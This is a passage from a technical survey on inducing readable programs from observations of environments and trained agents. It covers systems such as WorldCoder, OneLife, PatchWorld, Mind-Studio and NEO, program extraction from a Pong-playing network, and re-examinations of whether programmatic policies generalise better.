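The screen never shows the number of coins. In the recording, bullets appear at steps 32, 41 and 57, and other clicks have no effect. The algorithm first looks for a visible event that happens at exactly those three steps and finds none. It then takes the closest match, a click, and adds a hidden variable whose value must differ between clicks that produce a bullet and clicks that don't. Finally, it searches for events that could change this variable. The result is a small state diagram like the one L* builds for the lamp, but the algorithm has to learn it from a recording, without making queries.

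The game has three coins, but Mario never holds more than two at once in the recording, so the inferred counter stops at two. On new recordings, this program agreed with the original game 84.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 100% when Das and colleagues added two more recordings, while another game, Coins, needed seven.

The algorithm found programs that reproduced the recordings for 27 of Das and colleagues' 30 games, and 23 of these programs also agreed fully with the original games on new recordings. It also reproduced recordings of 21 of 27 games from another research group. Das and colleagues compared their search only with other versions of itself. They also made each recording by hand so that it would show every rule of the game, which nobody could do for a black box. The new recordings contained new sequences of clicks and key presses, so these recordings tested interventions on the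 player's input, but nobody set the hidden counter directly.

The method's main weakness was in handling random events. Autumn programs can contain them, but the search could infer only a few simple kinds. Of the 27 outside games, 19 involve chance, and Das and colleagues had no good way to measure accuracy on new recordings of those 19.

### Letting a language model write the rules

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes a world model in Python while an agent explores simple gridworlds and planning tasks. One function predicts the next state and another predicts the reward. If their predictions contradict the agent's observations, the language model debugs the code.

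The code must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find a way to some reward. Suppose the agent has a key and has never tried a locked door. Code in which the key opens the door and the goal is behind it is optimistic, so the agent tries the door. If the door stays shut, the language model has to revise the code. WorldCoder therefore tests the code's predictions by acting, but it tries only actions that might lead to reward.

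Tang and colleagues report that WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model at every step. It needs less computation than those agents because, once the code exists, predicting a state only requires running Python, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for text-based agents, adds that people can inspect such code and rerun it with exactly the same result. Getting the same result each time is an advantage only if the environment is also deterministic, as WorldCoder assumes.

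### One law for each change

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *One Life to Learn*. Their system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of Crafter-OO, their version of a survival game. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. A language model explores the game without any reward. It is given general knowledge of the genre, such as that hostile creatures exist, but not the rules of this game. Crafter-OO outputs its complete state as structured text with more than 100 entries.

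After each step, OneLife compares every entry of the state with its previous value. For each change it asks a language model to write a law, which is a short piece of Python with a precondition and an effect. A made-up step might lead to these laws:

| Entry | Before | After | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's x | 4 | 5 | If the action is "right" and the square is free, add 1 |
| Zombie's x | 9 | 8 | If the player is near, probably move closer |
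| Food | 8 | 7 | At any time, food may fall by 1 |

Each law predicts only the entries it concerns. For example, the food law makes no predictions about the zombie, so a wrong prediction about the zombie doesn't count against it.

A law can give several outcomes with different probabilities, and several laws can make predictions about the same entry. To combine them, OneLife gives each law i a weight θ<sub>i</sub> and calculates

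p(v) ∝ Π<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(v)<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup>

where φ<sub>i</sub>(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v. Suppose only one law applies to the zombie, and it gives a probability of 0.8 to moving closer and 0.2 to moving away. With a weight of 1, these probabilities stay as they are. With a weight of 0.5, their square roots are 0.894 and 0.447, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. With a weight of 0, both outcomes become equally likely and the law has no effect. OneLife chooses the weights that make the recorded steps most probable, which pushes the weights of wrong laws towards zero.

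The formula treats the entries as independent once the state and action are known, so it could not represent two creatures that move at random but always in opposite directions.

Khan and colleagues tested the model on 23 scenarios, each running a fixed script from a chosen state. At each step, the model ranked the true next state among 7 to 11 candidates. The false candidates break a rule, for example by giving the player a tool without the materials for it. The researchers also counted the edits needed to turn the model's predicted state into the true one.

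| Method | True state ranked first | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no learned weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

PoE-World is an earlier system that also combines many small programs. OneLife did better than PoE-World's weighting method in 16 of the 23 scenarios. OneLife ranked the true state first less than one time in five, so Khan and colleagues seem too generous in crediting it with an accurate understanding of the game's laws. However, the true state was often near the top. The average of 1 divided by its rank was 0.479, compared with 0.322 for the random model. The learned weights improved the ranking but not the predicted states.

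### How errors grow over many steps

All these figures are for a single step from a known state. When a model runs on its own predictions, each error also affects the steps after it. Suppose a program for the heater moves the room temperature 0.4 of the way to the target at each step instead of half:

| | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real temperature | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 |
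| Predicted from the last real temperature | 15.2 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Error | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Predicted from the last prediction | 15.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 19.0 |
| Error | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

By step 5, the error is about five times as large when the program uses its own predictions. The heater's error eventually disappears, because the real and predicted temperatures both settle at 20. In a skiing game, though, a speed that is wrong by 0.1 pixels per frame puts the skier 1.6 pixels off after 16 frames. If that is enough to hit a gate instead of passing it, the rest of the predicted run is useless.

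When each prediction is either right or wrong, multiplying the probabilities of being right at each step gives a rough estimate of the chance that a model gets every step right. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step has a 66% chance (0.95<sup>8</sup>) of getting all of 8 steps right, and a 21% chance for 30 steps. This assumes that errors are independent.

### Keeping track of what is out of sight

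Many environments show only part of their state at a time. In a text game, for example, the player reads that a drawer is closed but not what is inside. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, built world models for seven text environments, including mazes, household tasks, online shopping and the word game Wordle. Unlike the π-machine's programs, theirs keep a belief, which is a record of what the program takes to be true about the environment. A few functions update the belief and use it:

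1. The game prints that the drawer is closed. The *correct* function stores this and leaves the contents unknown.
2. The player opens the drawer. The *predict* function changes the drawer to open, and a *readout* function turns the new belief into the text it expects the game to print.
3. The game prints that the drawer is open and contains an apple. The correct function adds the apple to the belief.
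4. The player closes the drawer. The game no longer mentions the apple, but the belief still contains it, so the program can predict that the apple will reappear when the player opens the drawer again.

A language model writes these functions from recorded episodes. PatchWorld then runs them on other episodes and gives the language model up to 16 of the most serious errors to repair.

Bai and colleagues argue that a log alone can't show whether a program captures the structure of the environment, because a table of past episodes would reproduce the log just as well. They therefore accept a repair only if it reduces errors on episodes that the language model didn't use to write the program. This rules out a table, which has no entries for new episodes. But the same language model played all the episodes, so if it never tried to take an object from a closed drawer, a program that allows this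 would pass the check.

The accuracy measure, token F1, scores the overlap in words between the predicted and the actual text from 0 to 1. One version of the system, PatchWorld-Simple, uses only the program. Another, PatchWorld-Residual, first searches a table of texts from the training episodes and uses the program's readout if it finds no match.

| Method | One step | Fifth step, using its own predictions |
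|---|---|---|
| Language model predicts directly | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| PatchWorld-Simple | 0.57 | 0.31 or 0.40 |
| PatchWorld-Residual | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The two columns use slightly different selections of episodes. Bai and colleagues give one figure for PatchWorld-Simple at the fifth step in a table and another in their discussion. By either figure, PatchWorld-Simple lost more accuracy than WorldCoder, although they say that PatchWorld-Simple's belief limits the damage from earlier errors. WorldCoder doesn't keep a belief of this kind.

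The best one-step score in Bai and colleagues' comparison was 0.85, from Word2World, a neural network that they trained on the same episodes and whose rules remain in its weights. After repair, 53% of the PatchWorld programs' remaining errors came from turning the belief into text. Adding a table of old texts raised their score from 0.57 to 0.69 without improving any rules, so the word-overlap score partly reflects the memorising that Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid.

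### Choosing which transitions to show

A language model can read only a small part of a long log, and most of a log is repetitive. If the prompt contains only successful attempts to take an object, the simplest code that fits them makes every attempt succeed.

PatchWorld selects examples that show the same action working in one state and failing in another, and the language model has to find the condition that separates them. It replaces the names of objects with their types, so that taking a mug from a shelf and taking a book from a table count as the same kind of action. It sorts the outcomes into classes such as successful change and invalid action. It keeps at most five examples for each combination of action and outcome, and fills the prompt with up to 60 examples by cycling through the kinds of action. Without this selection, PatchWorld-Residual's one-step score fell from 0.69 to 0.49.

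In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose transitions from four Atari games by how much happens in them. Their score is a sum of points with fixed values, not an entropy in the usual sense, though they call it entropy-based. An object that moves two pixels to the right adds 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 points. An object that appears or disappears adds 10, a change in how two objects relate adds 4, and an explicit game event adds 10. A step in which the player picks up a key can therefore score 24 points or more, while a step of ordinary walking scores two or three.

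Mind-Studio also records only what changed in each transition. This made room for 279 transitions in the prompt, compared with 17 complete ones in their original order. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, the program learned from the 279 transitions predicted the player's exact position after one step in 46% of held-out cases, compared with 8% for the program learned from the 17. The two prompts differed in both the selection and the format of the transitions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the points contributed.

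Dong and colleagues then ask the language model for one complete program instead of a collection of separate laws. The program has to keep track of all the objects, move them, handle contacts, deaths and new arrivals, and draw the result. The order of these operations can be a rule of the game. If the player touches a rope and a skull in the same frame, the program has to check one first, and that order decides whether the player swings or dies. A weighted set of laws would combine the predictions of a rope law and a skull law, but the game never mixes the two outcomes.

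Some of the mechanism comes from a file that the language model receives along with the trace. The file lists the types of object, the allowed actions and the positions of walls. For Montezuma's Revenge, it also includes the rule that touching a skull kills the player. Without the file, one-step accuracy fell from 46% to 24%. A reader of the finished code can't tell which rules the language model inferred from the trace and which it copied from the file.

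### Trying actions that nobody took

Mind-Studio has the clearest test of interventions among these systems. Dong and colleagues freeze the real game, hold down each possible action for 8 frames (16 in Skiing), and do the same in the program from the same state. A prediction counts as correct only if the player ends at the same pixel in the program as in the real game. Since runs from the same state differ only in the action taken, any difference in their outcomes is an effect of the action.

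| Game | Training states, recorded action | Training states, all actions | Random play, all actions | PoE-World: random play, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 67% | 22% | 15% | 24% |
| Assault | 100% | 100% | 98% | 33% |
| Skiing | 100% | 83% | 70% | 67% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 51% | 26% | 12% | 3% |

In Alien, the program is right two thirds of the time for the recorded action, but less than a quarter of the time for all the actions available in the same states. Testing only the recorded actions would not have revealed this gap. The program for Assault passes the stricter test, so passing is possible at least in a game where the player only moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots.

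Errors compound here too. On random play of Montezuma's Revenge, accuracy for the recorded action fell from 46% after one step to 16% after eight frames. Dong and colleagues also attribute errors to the game's randomness, because their programs are deterministic and can't represent enemies that move or reappear at random.

Better predictions did not reliably lead to better play. Dong and colleagues gave the predictions to a language model that chose the actions, and compared 56 pairs of prediction methods that differed in accuracy. The more accurate method led to a better result in 16 pairs, the same result in 28 and a worse one in 12. The main language model used as the player reached five of eight goals in Montezuma's Revenge with every prediction method, and also with previews from the real game.

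Khan and colleagues wrote two plans for each of three scenarios in Crafter-OO, such as fighting two zombies immediately or making a sword first, and ran both in OneLife's model and in the real game. In every scenario, the plan that did better in the game also did better in the model. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a model with many small errors can still correctly rank two very different plans of around 18 steps.

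In PatchWorld's test, an agent considers up to eight actions at each step, the program predicts the text that would follow each one, and a language model picks an action. The agent completed 76.4% of tasks with PatchWorld-Simple, 75.7% when a language model made the predictions, and 74.4% without any predictions. It completed 69.3% with PoE-World and 64.4% with WorldCoder. Word2World reached only 63.5% despite its much higher word overlap, and PatchWorld-Residual reached 72.9%, also below PatchWorld-Simple. Bai and colleagues conclude that matching the text and supporting good decisions are different goals.

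PatchWorld-Simple's advantage over an agent without predictions depends on one environment, Maze, where it raised success from 83.3% to 100%. All the Maze scores are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six episodes. Excluding Maze, average success was 72.4% with PatchWorld-Simple and 72.9% without predictions. On the household tasks of AlfWorld, the program reduced success from 17.5% to 6%. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since a language model used about 64,000 tokens per task to make the same kind of prediction and the program used none. The test involves real actions, but the agent carries out only the one it picks, so the predictions for the other seven are never checked.

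### Programs made of learned symbols

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO, a system that receives pairs of observations from before and after a change, but not the actions in between. NEO explains each pair with a latent program. Unlike all the programs discussed so far, which are in source code, a latent program is a sequence of symbols whose meaning is encoded in the weights of a neural network.

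NEO first turns the "before" picture into a list of numbers. One network compares this list with the "after" picture and picks a symbol from a fixed set. Another network applies the symbol and produces a new list of numbers. NEO repeats these two steps until the result is close enough to the "after" picture. If an object has moved two squares left and one down, the program might be (7, 7, 2), where symbol 7 has come to mean "left" and symbol 2 "down".

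To test a program, Baek and colleagues infer it from one pair and apply it to the "before" picture of another pair that underwent the same change. They compared NEO with networks that describe the whole change in a single code. In a 10 × 10 grid where an object moves, the network with a continuous code reproduced 97.5% of the pairs it had just seen, but its codes worked on a second pair only 0.1% of the time. It had probably stored the "after" picture in the code, much as a table of recorded actions stores the heater's trace. NEO was trained on a third of the possible programs of up to three moves. The programs it inferred worked on a second pair 93.3% of the time when the change came from an unseen program of the same length, and 84.5% of the time when it came from a program of up to eight moves. All the single-code networks scored about zero on both tests.

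Longer programs were much harder in arithmetic, where NEO had to explain how one number became another through multiplications by 2, 3, 5 and 7. For example, 73 becomes 273,750 after six multiplications. NEO succeeded in only 2.3% of cases on programs of four to six steps, even though its training had included every shorter program. Its success rate rose to 70.7% when it sampled 1,024 programs and chose among them by majority vote. Baek and colleagues infer that it had learned the individual multiplications but had trouble choosing long sequences of them. A third domain used small photographs with edits such as rotation and changes in brightness, and NEO's predicted pictures were closer to the real ones than the other networks' were.

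To read (7, 7, 2), a person must first work out what the symbols do. One could apply symbol 7 to many pictures, see that the object always moves left, and name the symbol accordingly. But the name would only summarise the cases someone had tried, because the rule itself is in the network. Shorter programs don't help if each symbol does more. When Baek and colleagues penalised length more heavily, NEO combined several moves into one symbol, and success on unseen combinations fell from 97.6% to 16.0%. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the symbols may not match human concepts or real causes.

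Their test doesn't settle the question about causes. It uses new starting pictures and new combinations of moves, but the same generator produces all the pairs, and nobody changes a variable to see what happens. NEO does let a user replace a symbol in the middle of a program, but this intervenes on the model, not on the world it describes. *BabyTheorist* (2026), a benchmark that builds on this work, also shows the learner only pairs and tests it on unseen and longer programs.

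## Programs fitted to the outputs of trained models

Researchers can give a trained network any suitable input, as often as they like, so it should be one of the easier black boxes to study. They can record its outputs and search for a program that reproduces them, without looking at the weights. Penkov and Ramamoorthy searched for such a program for a network that plays Pong, but they only observed it playing a single game and didn't choose any inputs themselves.

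### One game of Pong

The player was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible move and makes the move with the highest estimate. Penkov and Ramamoorthy wanted to know how it positions its paddle to hit the ball when it is on the right side of the screen. They used a ready-made detector to extract the positions of the ball and both paddles from each frame, and coded the network's three possible moves as move(1), move(−1) and move(0). The π-machine found its best program in 38 iterations of about 3.2 seconds each, or roughly two minutes in total.

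Penkov and Ramamoorthy discuss its two best programs. The second-best is a proportional controller, which pushes the paddle towards the ball harder the further apart they are. The best is similar, but it multiplies the paddle's position by a slightly larger number than it uses for the ball's position.

They then let the winning program play 100 games, and it scored 11.1 on average. They compare this with 9.3 for a human and 18.9 for "an optimised DQN", without saying whether that DQN is the network they recorded. A game ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points, so it lies between −21 and 21 (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). A score of 11 therefore means winning by about 21 to 10. The program's average is above the human score of 9.3 but below the human score of 14.6 that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and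 colleagues (2024) list in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, taken from a different earlier study.

Penkov and Ramamoorthy blame the detector for the gap between the program and the network, because it misses some of the information available to the network. That may be part of the reason, but the language was also very limited. The program had no velocities, so it couldn't distinguish a rising ball from a falling one, and it had no if-statements, so it couldn't play differently when the ball was moving away.

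### Is the larger coefficient damping?

Penkov and Ramamoorthy interpret the larger coefficient on the paddle's position as "a small amount of damping" in its motion. They conclude that the network has learned the dynamics of controlling the paddle. Damping is resistance that grows with speed, like the resistance of a door closer. To see whether unequal coefficients have this effect, take 1.0 for the ball and 1.1 for the paddle as illustrative values:

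```
(move (- (* 1.0 ball) (* 1.1 agent)))
```

Suppose the output sets the paddle's speed, so that at each step the paddle moves by half the output. The ball stays at 50 and the paddle starts at 30.

| Step | Paddle with coefficients 1.0 and 1.0 | Paddle with coefficients 1.0 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 42.3 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| At rest | 50 | 45.5 |

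With unequal coefficients, the paddle stops where 1.1 times its position equals the ball's position. If the ball is at 50, the paddle stops at about 45.5, an error of about 4.5. If the ball is at 100, the paddle stops at about 90.9, so the error doubles. If the ball is at 0, there is no error. The larger coefficient therefore biases the paddle towards the zero point of the detector's coordinates.

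It doesn't consistently slow the paddle either. If the paddle starts at 70 and has to come back to 50, the output is −27 instead of −20, so the paddle moves faster. If the output set the paddle's acceleration instead of its speed, the paddle would swing back and forth around 45.5 and never settle, as happens without damping. A damping term would have to contain the paddle's velocity, which was not among the variables.

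The unequal coefficients may have other causes. The network may have learned to hit the ball off-centre. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the paddle is 16 pixels high and that only a hit with the outer 3 pixels at either end sends the ball off at an angle the opponent is likely to miss. Or the detector may measure the ball from its centre and the paddle from its top edge. That would create a constant offset, which a program without a constant term can only approximate with unequal coefficients. Holding the ball at several heights and recording where the network's paddle stops would help identify the cause, because a constant offset would be the same at every height, while the bias in the table would vary with height.

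### Same moves, same score, same reasons

A program's fidelity and its game score can differ a lot. According to Delfosse and colleagues, a point in Pong takes about 60 steps on average. A program that copies the network's move in 59 of those steps but makes the wrong move just as the ball arrives has 98% fidelity and can still lose every point. Another program could move aimlessly while the ball is on the far side and return in time to hit it. Its moves would often differ from the network's, but it would score just as well.

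A program can also match the network's moves and score without explaining the network, because the two may react to different objects. The score of 11.1 shows that following the ball is a decent way to play Pong, but it is weak evidence about how the network plays.

### Explaining one prediction at a time

A year before the π-machine, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, proposed programs as explanations of single predictions. Their black boxes were classifiers, which sort cases into classes. Explaining the prediction for one hospital patient, for instance, takes three steps:

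1. Make many copies of the patient's record, each with random changes.
2. Record what the classifier predicts for each copy.
3. Search for a short program that gives the same predictions, counting errors more heavily on copies that are similar to the original record.

The search minimises L + Ω, where L measures the disagreement and Ω the complexity. This has the same form as the π-machine's C + L, but Singh and colleagues set Ω to zero for programs with fewer than eight nodes in the syntax tree and to infinity for all others. A condition such as (and smoker (>= age 50)) has five nodes. For L they used the negative of the F1 score, which combines the proportion of the program's positive answers that are correct with the proportion of the classifier's positive answers that the program finds.

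They searched by simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes a random change to the program by adding, removing or replacing nodes. It keeps every improvement and, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes keeps a change for the worse, though less often as the search goes on. The language had if-statements, logic and arithmetic, but no loops.

Singh and colleagues tried the method on two public datasets with three kinds of classifier. One was a decision tree, which people can read, so they could compare the program with the tree's actual decision path. For one hospital patient, the program was almost correct but omitted the tree's check of whether the patient was alive. Random forests, which combine many trees, needed more complicated programs. These were a few worked examples from a prototype, and Singh and colleagues left user tests to future work.

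Unlike watching a single game, changing the inputs at random separates variables that always rise and fall together in the records. But a program of this kind describes the classifier only near one case, so the next patient may need a different program. Random changes can also produce combinations of values that no real patient could have, and the classifier's answers for these may mean little.

### Letting the network correct its imitator

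Another weakness of copying a player from its own games is that they contain few examples of how to recover from mistakes. A good Pong player rarely lets its paddle fall far behind the ball, so an imitator that makes one mistake is then in a position its training data doesn't cover. DAgger, an imitation method that predates the π-machine, deals with this by letting the imitator play. It records the states the imitator reaches, labels each with the action the original player would take, adds these examples to the data and fits the imitator again.

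Two systems from 2018 used this idea to turn networks into readable policies. In VIPER, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama fitted a decision tree to a network, giving more weight to states where a wrong move would lose more future reward by the network's own estimates. In the example of the 60-step point, the move just before the ball arrives would count for much more than the other 59. A decision tree is also simple enough in structure for software to check whether it has certain properties. Penkov and Ramamoorthy had proposed such checks for their programs but had not tried them.

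The other system, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), comes from Verma and colleagues' work on "programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning". *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A network first learns to drive a simulated racing car. NDPS then lists candidate programs by brute force and tunes their constants so that they imitate the network. It keeps the candidate that drives best and improves it by searching among similar programs.

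The language is designed for control engineering. Rajabpour and colleagues give an example that controls the engine speed, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track
    3.97 * (0.44 - rpm)
    + 0.01 * (sum of recent values of 0.44 - rpm)
    + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
else
    the same formula with 0.40 in place of 0.44
```

The first line of the formula responds to the current error and the second to errors that persist. The third damps changes in engine speed, opposing faster changes more strongly. The program can express this damping because the language lets it use earlier sensor readings.

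In its final stage, NDPS scores programs by a mixture of agreement with the network and driving performance. This suits the goal of finding a readable program that drives well, but it is worse for explaining the network, because a program can improve its score by doing something the network would not do. PROPEL, a 2019 successor, also changes the network to keep it close to what the language can express. The program then fits the network better, but this is no longer the original network that someone might have wanted to explain.

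Also in 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted state diagrams from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state from one symbol to the next. They used Angluin's L* algorithm with the network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the sequence. They looked for counterexamples by dividing the network's internal states into regions and comparing the resulting rough diagram with the one L* proposed. This search is more directed than random testing, but it requires reading the network's internal states, so the method isn't purely black-box.

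### Programs that read an irrelevant square

*Towards Explainable Decision Making with Neural Program Synthesis and Library Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023) uses LISP programs to imitate a trained agent that finds its way through mazes. The agent sees a 5 × 5 grid and can turn left, turn right or move forward. A program can look up what any square in the grid contains and compare it with something else.

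LibT5 fine-tunes a small language model on 50,000 random programs and the behaviour they produce. The model writes 100 programs for each stretch of a trained agent's actions, and DreamCoder's library method collects code that the successful programs share. The stretches start at five steps and grow longer from round to round. LibT5 could imitate stretches of up to 30 steps, while the agent's full runs took between 18 and 145 steps. It imitated more stretches, and longer ones, than DreamCoder or a plain search.

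Eberhardinger and colleagues found that the programs from DreamCoder and the plain search reproduced the agent's actions exactly but read only the square at (0, 0), in the corner of the agent's view. They concluded that such programs don't represent the agent's decisions. A search that tries many programs can easily match a short sequence of actions by accident, since five steps with three possible actions each allow only 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 different sequences.

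The programs from the language models often looked at the square in front of the agent, which seems much more sensible, but this is a judgement about what an agent ought to look at. Nobody tested whether changing that square, or the one in the corner, changed the agent's action. One of LibT5's programs compares two squares, turns left if they contain the same thing and otherwise moves forward. It fits its stretch of the agent's run, but it's hard to believe this is the agent's general rule. Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong if they don't cover the agent's complete run.

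### Players that watch the opponent

An explanation that looks sensible can be misleading, as an example from Pong shows. Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, which compute readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and use them to choose a move. A small network learns to choose the moves, and VIPER turns it into a decision tree. In the tree for Pong, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

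This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with only a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable indicator of the ball's position.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested the idea by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and ordinary networks that play from pixels dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles. The tests confirmed the hypothesis drawn from the tree, even for networks that the tree had not been fitted to.

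A network that plays from pixels was never trained on screens without an opponent, so it might fail simply because the picture is unfamiliar. A variant described in *HackAtari* (2024) avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that the variant overwrites the opponent's position in the game's memory whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. They report that performance drops both when the opponent is hidden and when its behaviour changes.

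To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs and retrained them. The new agents scored practically the same in the normal game (17.5, compared with 17.2 before) and could also play against an invisible opponent.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had reported the problem that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. Its agents, trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball, often won with 21 points. Against a human, or an opponent that tracks the ball only when it is approaching, they did no better than an agent moving at random. The report suggests the same reason for this. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later identified the flaw in a very small network trained on a custom version of Pong.

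This makes the π-machine's result harder to trust. Its trace came from the normal game, in which the ball and the opponent move almost together, so it has much the same weakness as the made-up Pong trace. Penkov and Ramamoorthy didn't test whether their network used the opponent's paddle, so we don't know whether their program is right about the ball.

### Do programs generalise better?

Penkov and Ramamoorthy expected programs to generalise well, and several later studies claimed to show that they do. Verma and colleagues reported that their driving programs could finish laps on new tracks where networks crashed. Trivedi and colleagues (2021) made a similar claim for LEAPS, a system that generates programs in the robot language Karel. Inala and colleagues (2020) did so for state machines that steer a car out of a parking space.

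Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined these experiments and argue that part of the gap came from differences that the original studies hadn't controlled. In the driving experiments, they suspected that the programs coped with sharper bends because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a more cautious reward. At each moment the reward is

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre of the track. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues used β = 0.5. When the car points straight ahead, the reward is V(β − |d|). Going faster then pays only while the car is within 0.5 of the centre, instead of within 1.

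| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks mostly finished on new tracks, in times close to the program's or better, so the crashes weren't an unavoidable result of using a network. But the table includes only networks that had learned to complete their training track, which was 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues also suspect, but didn't test, that the programs would generalise less well if they drove faster on the training tracks.

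In Karel, the difference was in the inputs. LEAPS programs can sense only the squares next to the robot, while one of the networks they had beaten received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, along with its own last action. The last action matters because a robot climbing a staircase can have the same view as one coming down. They trained on grids of at most 12 × 12 squares and tested on 100 × 100. These are the average returns, where 1 means that the task is complete:

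| Task, on a 100 × 100 grid | LEAPS program | Network with the whole grid | Network with the local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With the local view, the network did at least as well as LEAPS on every task. The wide view probably let the other network rely on features of small grids that don't hold on large ones. As with removing the opponent from Pong, the agent generalised better after losing access to part of its input.

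Parking was hard for both kinds of policy. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The networks' success rate fell from 86% in training to 18% in the test, and the state machines' fell from 26% to 16%. However, 2 of the 30 state machines solved every test case, and none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs have an advantage, and propose testing on problems that need a data structure such as a queue, which networks struggle to learn. In a maze with few walls, FunSearch wrote a correct breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on mazes of any size. Networks with memory mostly failed even on the maze size they had trained on. But this was a single run of FunSearch, and its language model will have seen breadth-first search many times. Rajabpour and colleagues also acknowledge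 that the algorithm jumps between distant squares, which a robot walking through a maze can't do.

Blüml and colleagues found a smaller advantage for readable policies when they tested agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. Decision-tree policies lost about 20% of their performance overall, less than any other kind of agent tested. But they also received ready-made objects instead of pixels, so the comparison has the same problem with inputs. About 130 people each tried one altered game, and on average they improved in 13 of 15 games. The trees still did badly in many games with changed rules, so a readable policy can depend on shortcuts too.

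A program that generalises better than the network it imitates isn't necessarily a better explanation of that network. If the network crashes on G-Track-2 and the program finishes the lap, the program is wrong about the network on that track, and an engineer who used it to check whether the network was safe would get the wrong answer. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether to use programs in place of networks. A program meant to explain a network should also reproduce its failures.

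### Game strategies for people to learn from

Readable strategies could also help people improve their own play. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, by Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, described two ways of learning such strategies.

Krishnan and colleagues used inductive logic programming to learn chess rules from games between human beginners. This method searches for rules that cover positive examples and exclude negative ones. Each chess rule lists conditions on the position and the move, and suggests the move if they all hold. For example, a rule for a fork would require the moved piece to attack two enemy pieces at once. The researchers learned the rules from 1,297 positions and tested them on 100 others.

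The study used the chess engine Stockfish 14 to measure how far a rule's move was from the beginner's. By this measure, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, but almost any sensible rule about chess should do that.

The second method writes Karel programs with a transformer trained on 50,000 example programs. Across six tasks, it got a higher return than LEAPS on four, the same on one and a lower return on one, and it tried far fewer programs. In the maze task, it reached a return of 1.0 after 63 programs, while LEAPS reached 0.97 after 295. In the marker-topping task, it reached 0.66 after 63 programs, while LEAPS reached 0.80 after 30,278. These counts leave out the programs used for training. LEAPS dates from 2021, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would do against current language models.

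Krishnan and colleagues want players to learn from the strategies, but they haven't yet tested whether players can. Their programs also don't explain a trained model, because the chess rules imitate people and the Karel programs are scored on how well they complete the task.

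## Programs put in place of parts of a neural network

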